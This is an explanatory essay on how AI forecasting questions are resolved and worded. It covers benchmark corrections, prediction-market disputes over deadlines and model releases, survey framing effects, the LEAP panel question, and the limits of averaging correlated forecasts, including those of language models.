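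In Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. If correct answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62%. The real effect may have been smaller, since Epoch's summary does not specify how each error affected the marking. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's announcements, reports that the correction raised scores but left the models' ranking broadly similar.

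This matters for any question with a threshold. One Polymarket contract, which Struct displays, required Google's Gemini 3 to score at least 40% on FrontierMath, among other conditions. If a similar contract had been open on 12 June, a model might have passed the threshold overnight without improving. Resolving the contract on the old version of the benchmark would follow what traders had agreed to, but rely on answers known to be wrong. The new version would measure ability better, though nobody had that test in mind when they made their forecasts. Questions that had already resolved No because the best score was slightly too low are harder still, since reopening them would change the forecasting scores of everyone who took part.

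METR and Epoch also have ties to OpenAI, whose models they test. OpenAI had to review and approve METR's post about Sol, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. OpenAI funded Epoch's FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems. There is no sign that either arrangement affected the numbers above, but a question writer who wants an independent source has few to choose from.

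Since the correction changed rankings less than scores, a question about which model is best would probably have been easier to resolve than one about whether a score passed a threshold. But questions about rankings still need rules for ties. Several sites use the LMArena leaderboard, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Kalshi's contract terms break ties in rank by higher score, then by more votes, then by earlier release. A Polymarket contract for November 2025, which Struct copied, used the score and broke ties by the alphabetical order of the companies' names, so Google would have beaten xAI in a tie.

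The leaderboard can also show scores with or without an adjustment for the style of the answers. Robinhood's *Best AI in Jan 2026* uses the unadjusted ranking, while the small Polymarket contract from April used the adjusted one. Two people could therefore bet on different models being the best on the same day and both win.

### When the news comes after the deadline

Even a fact that nobody doubts can cause a dispute if it becomes public too late. A Polymarket contract with more than $80 million in trading volume depended on whether Strategy, a company that owns a very large amount of Bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May 2026. On 1 June, Strategy told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May, for roughly $2.5 million according to The Block's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed Strategy bitcoin sale market*.

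Bitcoinist's *Polymarket Users Cry Foul After $85 Million Bet On MicroStrategy's Bitcoin Sale* reports that the company's filing gave its figures as of 4 p.m. on 31 May. The contract's deadline was 11:59 p.m. that day, so the sale took place in time, but the public learned of it a day later. Users challenged two proposals to resolve the contract as No, which sent it to a UMA vote. According to Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray*, some token holders defended No because the announcement came after the deadline. The contract's page now lists the outcome as No, Coin Insider reports, although the same filing counted for a contract with a deadline of 30 June. Someone who saw only the two results would wrongly conclude that Strategy first sold in June.

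There is a reasonable case for requiring confirmation by the deadline, because it lets a contract settle promptly and prevents a forgotten document from reversing the result months later. But the traders who bet on Yes could point out that the original question was about when the sale happened. Frances explains in *Polymarket Is Refusing to Pay Out on an $80 Million Bitcoin Bet* that Polymarket added its note excluding later confirmation only after the disagreement had begun. The note looks more like a new condition than a clarification. The contract could have avoided the problem by requiring the sale to happen by 31 May and allowing two more weeks for evidence.

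Forecasters need to know which rule applies, because the probabilities can differ a lot. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that a laboratory will have a system with some ability by December and, if it does, a 50% chance that the laboratory will announce it by then. The forecast should be 60% if the question is about the ability and 30% if it requires an announcement by the deadline.

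This gap is common in AI because companies use new models internally before they announce them. OpenAI's account of its work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, is an unusually precise example. OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August 2026 and began testing it on such problems on 1 September. On 8 September it announced a proof. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes OpenAI describing the model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", which it had begun to release only five days earlier. If a question about such a proof had closed on 7 September, the public evidence would have supported No, although OpenAI almost certainly had the proof by then.

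Staff at the laboratories know about such results before other forecasters do. Drew reported in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that four accounts made over $13,000 from well-timed bets on an OpenAI release in December 2025.

How long the gap lasts also depends on the evidence a question requires. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to Navier–Stokes, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* requires a peer-reviewed paper or a submission that the institute has officially accepted. The institute waits at least two years after publication before it considers a solution, according to The Dreamers, so acceptance could not come before late 2028. Manifold's *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* does not require the institute's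 recognition and could resolve much sooner.

The stricter question also requires the AI to produce the complete argument by itself, without new mathematical insights from people. This condition may be harder to judge. Axios reports that questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians have overshadowed OpenAI's announcement. If that research turned out to have contributed to the proof, the question's author would have to decide how much human help is too much, possibly while the mathematicians involved were still arguing about it.

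### Whether Anthropic released Claude Mythos

Many AI contracts depend on what counts as "released". The contracts in Polymarket's *OpenAI's Astra released by…?* required OpenAI to make GPT-6 Astra available to the general public. On 3 September, OpenAI gave access to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". The nearest deadlines were 31 August and 15 September, so a delay of a few days was unlikely to matter, but it could have decided the outcome of a contract with a deadline of 3 September.

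Contracts on Anthropic's Claude Mythos were harder to settle. The public first heard of the model through a leak, and Polymarket then offered contracts on its release by various dates. Under the rules copied by Betapoly, Anthropic had to make the model available to the general public, and private access did not count. The model also had to have "Claude Mythos" in its name or be confirmed as the leaked model by Anthropic or a consensus of credible reports.

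On 9 June 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of vetted partners could use, and Claude Fable 5, which was released to the public. The two models have the same underlying architecture, but Fable 5 includes safeguards that block its most advanced abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Octagon AI, which analyses prediction markets, inferred from the market's reaction that traders saw Fable 5 as a separate product.

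The case for No was that the model with the right name was private and the public model had a different name. The case for Yes was that the rules allowed another name, so if Fable 5 was essentially the leaked model with safeguards added, the public could use that model on 9 June. The rules did not specify how much a company could restrict a model before it counted as a different one.

The market appears to have resolved to Yes. Struct's copy of Polymarket's data shows the contracts for 9 and 10 June at 100% Yes, with volumes of about $1.2 million and $0.8 million. Someone who correctly predicted that Anthropic would keep the unrestricted model from the public could still have lost money on the contract.

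Polymarket wrote a broader rule for the next contract. Its text, which Orrery reproduces, calls Fable 5 a "Mythos-class" model and accepts any later public model that Anthropic officially describes that way. That description is much easier to check than whether two models are the same, but it lets Anthropic affect the outcome by choosing the label.

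## How wording changes the answer

Even a forecasting question with clear criteria and an undisputed outcome can produce misleading forecasts, because people's answers depend on how researchers ask. The best evidence comes from surveys in which researchers described the same event in two ways, or asked for the estimate in two formats, and compared the medians. In the most extreme case, one group's medians differed by a factor of 750,000.

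### Percentages and odds

That result comes from a public survey that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran alongside its 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks. The respondents were 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, according to a post by FRI and Bridget Williams. FRI recruited them on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and gave them some of the tournament's questions. They gave the probability that humanity would be extinct by 2100 as a percentage, and the median was 5%.

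FRI then surveyed the same sample again using a different form. It began with ten examples of events with known probabilities, such as a fair coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the missing number in "1 in X" for human extinction, and the median answer was 1 in 15 million.

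| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds, beside examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Anyone weighing the costs and benefits of preventing extinction could reach opposite conclusions depending on which of these answers they used. In a world of about 8 billion people, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530.

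The public's 5% was between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), FRI's research director recalls wondering whether the tournament had taught FRI anything it could not have learned from random people on the internet. The odds make the public's agreement with the experts much less informative. If people can move from 5% to 1 in 15 million after reading ten examples, their 5% was probably not a settled view.

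The Forecasting Research Institute had changed both the format and the context, so the survey can't show which mattered more. In a discussion below the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader expected odds to lower the answers even with very few examples, because people mostly see odds used for unlikely events, such as winning the lottery, and percentages for things like elections. To this reader, 0.1% felt like a low estimate of the risk of extinction and 1 in 1,000 like a high one, although they are the same number. Another reader thought the examples might be responsible and suggested testing this by showing one group the rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and another group odds for ordinary events, such as 1 in 6 for the roll of a die.

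Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when FRI removed the least likely event from its list of examples, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. The original median of 1 in 15 million is also suspiciously close to the 1 in 10 million listed for the future president. Karger thinks the people who chose the lowest number may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or may have picked it to express that they thought the risk was very low.

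Percentages can mislead in the other direction, toward estimates that are too high. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. On a New York Times podcast, she called herself an optimist about the risk of human extinction from AI, then put that risk at about 15%. For many respondents, 5% and 1 in 15 million may both have meant little more than "unlikely".

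This result concerns very small probabilities, so it doesn't show that a different form would move the chance people give a benchmark score from 30% to 1 in a million. Most people have some experience with chances of around 30%, from weather forecasts for example, and forecasters can practise by checking such estimates against outcomes, which they can't do for human extinction.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to experts. An FRI employee who helped design the tournament, commenting in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought the effect was probably weaker among the tournament's participants than among the public, because most of the experts already had considered views on the risks and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but the public's answers changed so much that even a far weaker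 effect would matter. If odds lowered the superforecasters' median by a factor of only 1,000, their 1% would become 1 in 100,000. When Karger gave his interview in 2024, FRI had not tried the second form on experts or superforecasters.

Researchers can test which format works better by asking people for the chance of events with known frequencies, such as being killed by lightning or a falling refrigerator, and comparing the answers with the statistics. Karger mentioned one such experiment, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, in which some formats produced more accurate answers than others. It had only a few hundred participants at the time, and Karger didn't know whether the result would hold up.

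### Tasks and occupations

Wording also changes AI researchers' answers, and the effect isn't limited to tiny probabilities. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed them several times since 2016 about when machines will outperform people at work, asking some participants about tasks and others about occupations.

The version about tasks uses the term "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The version about occupations uses the term "full automation of labor". This means that, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than humans. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, gives these combined forecasts from the 2023 survey:

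| Machines outperform humans in | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

At the 50% level, the forecast for full automation of labour is 69 years later than the one for high-level machine intelligence. This is odd, because an occupation seems to consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task a nurse does can do the job. Full automation of labour should therefore become possible no later than high-level machine intelligence, and possibly sooner, since some tasks may not belong to any occupation.

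Different people answered the two versions, so no individual researcher necessarily gave contradictory answers. But both groups came from the same survey, and it is hard to believe that one happened to contain people who expected progress to take so much longer. A similar gap appeared in other years. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that researchers gave much later dates for occupations than for tasks in 2016. In 2022 the gap was even wider, at about 104 years, with dates of about 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations.

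One possible defence of the researchers is that the questions really are different. A member of the LEAP team thought it reasonable to dispute that doing all tasks is the same as doing all occupations. A job may also require someone to notice which task needs doing next, keep several tasks going at once and take responsibility when something goes wrong. However, these are arguably tasks too, and the definition of high-level machine intelligence covers every task.

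A more realistic explanation may be that "tasks" makes people think of translating a page or fixing code, while "occupations" makes them think of plumbers, surgeons and the professional bodies that license them. In its 2022 definition of high-level machine intelligence, AI Impacts told researchers to think about what would be feasible, not what society would adopt, and to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Respondents may find these instructions harder to follow when they picture an entire profession. The surveys' totals don't show which explanation is right.

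The headline forecast also depends on which wording is used. For 2022, AI Impacts reported a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2059, a figure that excluded the answers about occupations. Using only those answers would have made the headline date a century later.

Comparisons over time are safer when the wording stays the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for tasks moved 13 years closer and the date for occupations moved 48 years closer. Both changes support the claim that researchers had come to expect faster progress, but they differ on how much faster. The 2047 date for tasks is close to the median year of 2050 in FRI's AGI question, but this doesn't show that the two groups of experts agree, because FRI's question is about occupations.

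### Fixing the year or fixing the probability

Researchers can ask about the timing of the same event in two ways. In what AI Impacts calls the fixed-years framing, they name a year and respondents give the probability that the event will have happened by then. In the fixed-probabilities framing, they name a probability, such as 50%, and respondents give the year by which they think the event will be that likely to have happened. For someone with complete and consistent beliefs, both kinds of answer would be points on the same curve of cumulative probability over time.

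Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, used both versions in a May 2024 survey, showing each respondent only one. The respondents were 582 AI researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults. They were asked whether an AI system would have subjective experience, defined as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceptions and feelings such as pleasure and pain.

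| Question | Median AI researcher | Median US adult |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that such a system exists now (2024) | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year with a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year with a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |

The median answers to the two versions of the question are not very consistent. Researchers who chose a year gave 2100 for a 90% chance, but those who chose a probability gave only 70% for 2100. The difference is larger among the public, who gave a 90% chance by 2075 when choosing a year but a 60% chance by 2100 when choosing a probability. A straight line between the probabilities for 2034 and 2100 reaches 50% in about 2071 for researchers and about 2078 for the public, two to three decades later than the 2050 that both groups gave when they chose the year.

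Part of the difference may arise because people who had to choose a year couldn't answer "never". Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made the dates earlier and less reliable. On a separate question, the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI systems would never have subjective experience. Someone who believes this can't consistently name a year by which the chance will reach 90%, because it never rises above 75%. If the people who had to choose a year were typical of the sample, at least half of them had no consistent answer to the question about the 90% year. FRI avoids this problem in its AGI question by asking people to name a year on the assumption that the event happens.

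Dreksler and colleagues fitted a continuous probability curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the two versions in the median dates that these curves implied. This result is more reassuring, because with such a large sample, they would probably have noticed if the wording had moved most people's dates by decades. But the test depends on the fitted curves, which estimate people's beliefs about years and probabilities they weren't asked about.

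So the wording may have had little effect on when a typical respondent expected the event, even though it clearly affected the numbers journalists would be likely to quote. A newspaper could use this one survey to report either that Americans consider subjective experience in AI almost certain by 2075 or that they consider it only slightly more likely than not by the end of the century. Wording might matter less for a question about a benchmark, since people understand what a score of 90% would mean much better than they understand how anyone could tell that a machine feels pain.

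### A question about the panel itself

FRI's dispute over its LEAP panel is harder to assess, because FRI used only one version of the question. In the panel's first survey, in 2025, respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer on its own. FRI then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. This is a panel-settled question, meaning that its outcome is what a named group of people will say at a later date.

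Murphy and colleagues published the results in November 2025. On average, experts gave 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. Murphy and colleagues used averages here because, unlike medians, these always add up to 100%. But they presented the 23% as the chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario, which is not what FRI had asked.

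In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025), titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates three things that the number could mean:

- the chance that progress will be rapid
- the chance that the panel will say "rapid", meaning that more panelists choose it than any other scenario
- the share of panelists who will say "rapid"

FRI had asked what share of panelists would say "rapid". A footnote in its paper described the question as if it were about the chance that the panel would say "rapid", and the main text described the answer as the chance of rapid progress.

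Suppose a respondent believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90 out of 100 panelists to say "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20 to say so if it isn't. "Rapid" would win with 90 votes but lose with 20, because the other 80 votes would be split between two scenarios, at least one of which would get at least 40. So the chance that the panel will say "rapid" is also 23%.

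The share is more difficult. She thinks it will be either 90% or 20%, but she has to give a single number, and the best choice depends on how FRI scores it. Under squared error, the penalty she should expect for answering *s* is

0.23 × (90 − *s*)² + 0.77 × (20 − *s*)².

This is smallest when *s* is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 = 36.1.

If FRI used absolute error instead, the penalty would be the distance between her answer and the outcome, and her best answer would be 20. Raising it to 21 would have a 23% chance of bringing her one point closer to the outcome and a 77% chance of taking her one point further away.

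| What she estimates | Her best answer |
|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 23% |
| Chance that the panel says "rapid" | 23% |
| Share who say "rapid", under squared error | 36% |
| Share who say "rapid", under absolute error | 20% |

According to titotal, LEAP scores forecasts by squared error. The forecaster's best answer is therefore 36, even though she is certain that the share will not be close to 36%. If she entered her belief of 23%, her expected penalty would be about a fifth higher.

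The chance that the panel will say "rapid" can also differ from her belief that progress will be rapid, if she thinks the majority might be wrong. Suppose her belief is 23%, and the panel has a 90% chance of saying "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it is slower. The total chance of a "rapid" verdict is then about 36% (21% for a correct verdict and 15% for an incorrect one). Even a 10% chance of error in each direction would raise the figure from 23% to 28%.

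### What the 23% could mean

The calculation also works in reverse. If a respondent expects a share *a* of the panel to say "rapid" when it is true and a share *b* when it is not, the best answer under squared error is *s* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, where *p* is the believed chance of rapid progress. This gives

*p* = (*s* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

If the respondent above, with *a* = 90% and *b* = 20%, answered 23%, she would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. Someone with *a* = 60% and *b* = 10% who gave the same answer would believe the chance was 26%, and someone who expected the panel to be unanimous and correct would believe it was 23%. FRI did not ask what respondents expected of the panel, so nobody can convert the published average into a belief about AI.

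Yarrow Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) first raised this problem and compared it to an election. If a model predicts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning the election could easily be 80%, not 55%.

Bouchard's other analogy is less damaging to FRI than it looks. In it, forecasters are asked what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. The outcome will be close to 0% or 100%, so Bouchard argued that someone who thinks an eruption slightly more likely than not should answer 100%. That is correct if forecasts are scored by absolute error. Under squared error, someone who gives the eruption a 51% chance does best by answering 51%. FRI's method therefore recovers the probability for a fact that every expert will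 recognise.

It is hard to imagine experts agreeing unanimously in 2030 on how much AI progressed over the previous five years. They disagree even about what existing systems can do, and a member of the LEAP team told Bouchard that some people thought the slow scenario had already been achieved in 2025.

All of this assumes that respondents understood the question and worked out the best answer, which is doubtful. The question was three and a half pages long, including the scenario descriptions, and titotal points out that it didn't end with a reminder of what to estimate. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said he had misread it. Others probably did too, since FRI's own researchers confused the three meanings in their paper. The public sample also answered the question. The average of 23% probably mixes answers to different questions, which can't be separated now.

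### Whether the slow scenario was slow

Bouchard's main objection was about the scenarios. Respondents had to divide 100% among three futures, and even the slowest one included a good deal of progress. By the end of 2030, AI could:

- do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person around eight hours
- write literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student
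- produce a three-minute song that listeners would rate as highly as one from a major record label
- make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, using a robot that is slower than most people and needs occasional help

The scenarios were about what AI could do, whether or not anyone used it. But the AI had to be reliable and cost no more than a human professional would earn in the same time.

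Bouchard considered this close to AGI, if not AGI outright, and put the chance of such capabilities by 2030 at well under 0.1%. Murphy and colleagues had summarised the same scenario as progress that levels off near the current state of the technology. They were apparently focusing on different parts of it. Coding systems have since improved so much that the software jobs no longer seem ambitious, though the household robots still might. Bouchard noted that Metaculus forecasters, who tend to expect rapid progress, gave a median date of mid-2032 for a reliable general household robot. In the comments on titotal's post, Bouchard added that Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst known for his optimism about robots, expected general-purpose humanoids for household chores to take about another decade. Both forecasts concern robots much more capable than the one in the scenario, which manages a dishwasher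 in some homes with occasional help.

The scenarios may have acted as an anchor, a starting point that pulls people's estimates towards it. If FRI calls a world with household robots "slow", respondents may conclude that well-informed people expect at least that much progress and raise their own estimates. Someone who expects AI to stagnate must choose the slow scenario as the closest match, because none describes stagnation.

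The LEAP team member replied that the question was meant to work this way. "Best matching" also covers progress slower than the slow scenario or faster than the rapid one, and the team member said the panel was sophisticated enough to understand that. More scenarios would have covered more possibilities but lengthened an already long survey, and tired respondents give worse answers. The team member conceded that the published results should have included the words "best matching" and promised to add them.

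This answers the complaint that some futures were missing, but it doesn't rule out anchoring, which can affect even people who understand the question. The average expert gave almost half of the total to the middle scenario. Experts may have treated the scenarios as a scale and stayed near its centre, or they may have thought moderate progress was the most likely. To distinguish between these explanations, FRI would have to give some respondents a different set of scenarios, perhaps one in which the slow scenario involves no significant improvement on 2025, as another reader suggested. The team member said that LEAP was testing the effects of framing and would publish the results.

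### Why FRI asked what the panel would say

Given these problems, titotal wondered why FRI had not asked directly how likely rapid progress was. FRI replied that it wants to check its forecasters' accuracy. In 2030, people may disagree about which scenario came true, so nobody could score a direct answer. But FRI can count how many panelists choose "rapid" and reward the forecasters who predicted that number well.

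This is a good reason, because panel-settled questions are one of the few ways to score forecasts on matters that no leaderboard or statistical office will ever settle. FRI had already tried a related idea in its 2022 tournament, paying bonuses to participants who accurately predicted others' forecasts. It hopes this skill will be an early sign of accuracy on questions that take decades to resolve. So far, FRI has found that the participants who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. It will take much longer to find out whether they were also more accurate about the world.

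But people may not be very good at predicting a group's opinion. Dreksler and colleagues asked respondents to guess when AI researchers and the public would expect AI to have subjective experience. The guesses tended to be earlier than the dates the groups gave, although both groups estimated their own median accurately in the version of the question that fixed the probability. The LEAP forecast would include any error respondents make about the panel, as well as any error about AI.

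Karger also argued that a panel is more trustworthy than any one of its members. He imagined a stubborn expert, Bob, who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Bob's own opinion is worthless, but he might still be able to predict what his colleagues will conclude, and FRI can reward him for predicting it accurately. titotal answered that one number can't separate a forecaster's view of AI from their view of the panel. A forecast of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance and trusts the panel to recognise it, or from someone who thinks the panelists will choose at random.

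Another reader offered a defence that FRI had not used. Researchers often ask people what others think because people answer more honestly about embarrassing opinions that way. This might help with AI if, for example, laboratory employees felt pressure to sound optimistic. But the method relies on people projecting their own views onto others, and FRI's scoring rewards them for setting those views aside when they expect the panel to disagree.

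FRI corrected the three passages in its paper that had misdescribed the result, and Bouchard noted the change on 2 December 2025. The paper now states that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to say that the rapid scenario is the closest match. This describes the question accurately, but the correction can't fix any answers from people who misunderstood the question. Karger objected to calling the error important, since each of the paper's five main findings rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the problems with this question do not invalidate the paper's other results, which titotal had not checked in the same detail. But titotal pointed out that only a handful of the paper's 18 questions were about AI progress in general, and that FRI had cited this result twice when it announced the paper.

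As a replacement, titotal suggests three questions:

1. What are the chances of slow, moderate and rapid progress?
2. What are the chances that each of these will be the panel's most common answer?
3. If progress really is rapid, what percentage of the panel will say so? (Respondents would answer the same question for the other scenarios.)

The direct question would record what people believe, and the others would give FRI answers it could score. The question about the panel's most common answer seems the most useful addition. Its outcome is yes or no for each scenario, so the Brier score rewards an honest probability. The respondent in the example above could answer 23% to both this question and the direct one. If her answers differed, FRI would learn that she expected the panel to get it wrong. FRI's later AGI question, which a majority of the panel will settle, is similar.

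The question about what panelists will say if progress really is rapid is harder to score than titotal suggests. Someone would first have to decide whether progress had been rapid, and FRI turned to the panel because it expected people to disagree about that. FRI could let each respondent decide, as titotal's wording implies, but then people could improve their scores in 2030 by choosing the scenario that best fit their old forecast.

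## What pooling many guesses can and cannot correct

Averaging guesses improves accuracy more when more of the error differs from person to person. If a survey's wording leads everyone to guess too low, the average will also be too low.

### The arithmetic of an average

Suppose three people forecast the best score that any AI system will reach on a test this year. They guess 60%, 70% and 95%, and the best score turns out to be 80%. Their average guess is 75%, which is only five points off, although their individual guesses were off by 20, 10 and 15 points.

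For any set of guesses,

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − spread of the guesses,

where the spread is the average squared distance between the guesses and their own mean. In symbols, if the guesses *x*₁ to *x*ₙ have the mean *c* and the outcome is *y*, then

(*c* − *y*)² = (1/*n*) Σ(*x*ᵢ − *y*)² − (1/*n*) Σ(*x*ᵢ − *c*)².

This follows from writing each error as (*x*ᵢ − *c*) + (*c* − *y*), squaring it, and averaging over the guesses. The cross terms sum to zero because the differences between the guesses and their mean sum to zero.

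In the example, the individual squared errors are 400, 100 and 225, which average 241.7. The guesses' squared distances from their mean of 75 are 225, 25 and 400, which average 216.7. The difference is 25, the square of the crowd's five-point error.

Some textbooks call this identity the diversity prediction theorem. Since the spread can't be negative, the squared error of the average guess is never larger than the average squared error of the individual guesses. The same is true of probabilities, because the Brier score is a squared error. This isn't always true if the median, which Metaculus uses, replaces the average guess.

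The average can still be less accurate than the best individual guess, because disagreement can't offset an error that shifts every guess in the same direction. If all three people had guessed ten points lower, at 50%, 60% and 85%, the spread would still be 216.7, but the average guess of 65% would miss by 15 points, while the guess of 85% would miss by only five.

More disagreement doesn't always help either. If a fourth person joins the original three and guesses 5%, the spread rises to about 1,081, but the average individual squared error rises more, to about 1,588. The crowd's guess falls to 57.5%, which is 22.5 points off.

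### Why a larger crowd may hardly help

The identity describes a single set of guesses after the outcome is known. To see what more people would add in general, suppose that each person's error has a standard deviation of *s* (roughly its typical size) and averages zero over many questions. Suppose also that the errors of any two people have a correlation of *r*. If *r* is 0, one person's error tells us nothing about another's. If *r* is 1, everyone makes the same error. The variance of the average of *n* guesses is then

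*s*²[(1 − *r*)/*n* + *r*].

This comes from adding *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs*², then dividing by *n*². Only the first term in the brackets shrinks as the crowd grows.

With *s* = 10 points and *r* = 0.3, the typical error of a crowd of ten is √(100 × 0.37), or 6.1 points. For a crowd of 1,000, it is √(100 × 0.3007), or 5.5 points. Adding 990 people reduces the error by only about 0.6 points, and no crowd could reduce it below about 5.5. The table gives the typical error for other correlations.

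| People | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 6.1 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 8.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 8.8 |

If people's errors have a correlation of *r*, the average of an unlimited crowd is only as accurate as the average of 1/*r* independent people, which is about three people when *r* is 0.3. Drawing on different sources of information can therefore improve accuracy more than adding people. Ten people whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 do better than 1,000 people with a correlation of 0.3. This holds even if each of the ten has a typical error (*s*) of 12 instead of 10, because their average would have a typical error of 5.2, compared with 5.5 for the larger crowd.

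The formula also assumes that, over the long run, the group's guesses are not too high or too low on average. If they are too low by *b* points on average, the crowd's expected squared error is larger by *b*², however many people are in it.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three language models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions on all kinds of subjects. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors in earlier research cited in the paper. With a correlation of 0.77, averaging all three models reduces the typical error by only 8%, so asking a second and a third chatbot adds little accuracy.

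The comparison with people is rough, however. Spiro measured each error as the difference between the probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. If one forecaster says 40%, another says 60% and the event happens, both errors are negative, even if the forecasters worked independently. Part of the 0.77 correlation therefore comes from the outcomes, and human forecasters might have shown a higher correlation if Spiro had measured their errors in the same way on the same questions.

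### Why AI forecasters tend to be wrong together

Some shared error is unavoidable, because the same surprise can throw off every forecaster. Bitcoin mining once drove up the price of graphics chips so much that the answer to a Metaculus question fell far outside the range forecasters expected. On other questions, scores rose less than forecasters expected, apparently because nobody had tried to improve them.

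Forecasters also use the same sources. Someone extrapolating AI progress will probably start with METR's time horizons or a well-known benchmark, so a flaw in one of these measurements can affect thousands of forecasts. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasts of AGI rely heavily on a few models of how computing power leads to progress. Single teams or individuals built most of these models, and few outsiders have tried to reproduce them. Forecasts that agree could therefore be wrong for the same reason. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasting platforms may attract technologists whose views differ from those of a more representative group.

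Combining a crowd's probabilities also won't produce a possibility that nobody in the crowd has considered. Sempere points out, for example, that observers in general failed to predict the rise of large language models.

Chatbots may make people's forecasts more alike. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, finds that automated forecasters are now nearly as accurate as the Metaculus crowd, so volunteers have a good reason to consult them. Spiro looked for this effect in 179 questions that were already open when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards the true outcomes. After accounting for the movement towards the true outcomes, Spiro found no significant movement towards the models' answers.

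This result isn't very reassuring. Spiro had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one estimated. Spiro also compared the last forecast before November 2022 with the first one after the start of February 2023, when few people can have made a habit of asking a chatbot for probabilities. Using the much better models of 2026 could have a larger effect.

Spiro also found that, on questions that resolved before ChatGPT came out, the crowd's forecasts were too high or too low in largely the same subject areas as the models' (a correlation of 0.87). Spiro infers that the models picked up human biases from their training text. This is weak evidence, though, because the comparison covers only five subject areas.

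### The Metaculus record on AI

Metaculus volunteers have the longest public record of forecasting AI, but most of the published analyses predate current models. The best known is *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023). The grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) commissioned the tournament in 2019. It had prize money and 111 questions, which ran for anywhere from about six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously, and Prieto scored the forecasts as they stood when each question closed.

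These questions asked for a number, such as a benchmark score or a count of papers, and forecasters answered with a probability distribution over a range. Prieto used a log score, on which higher is better and a forecast that treats every value in the range as equally likely gets zero. The average was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions of this type on Metaculus. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero.

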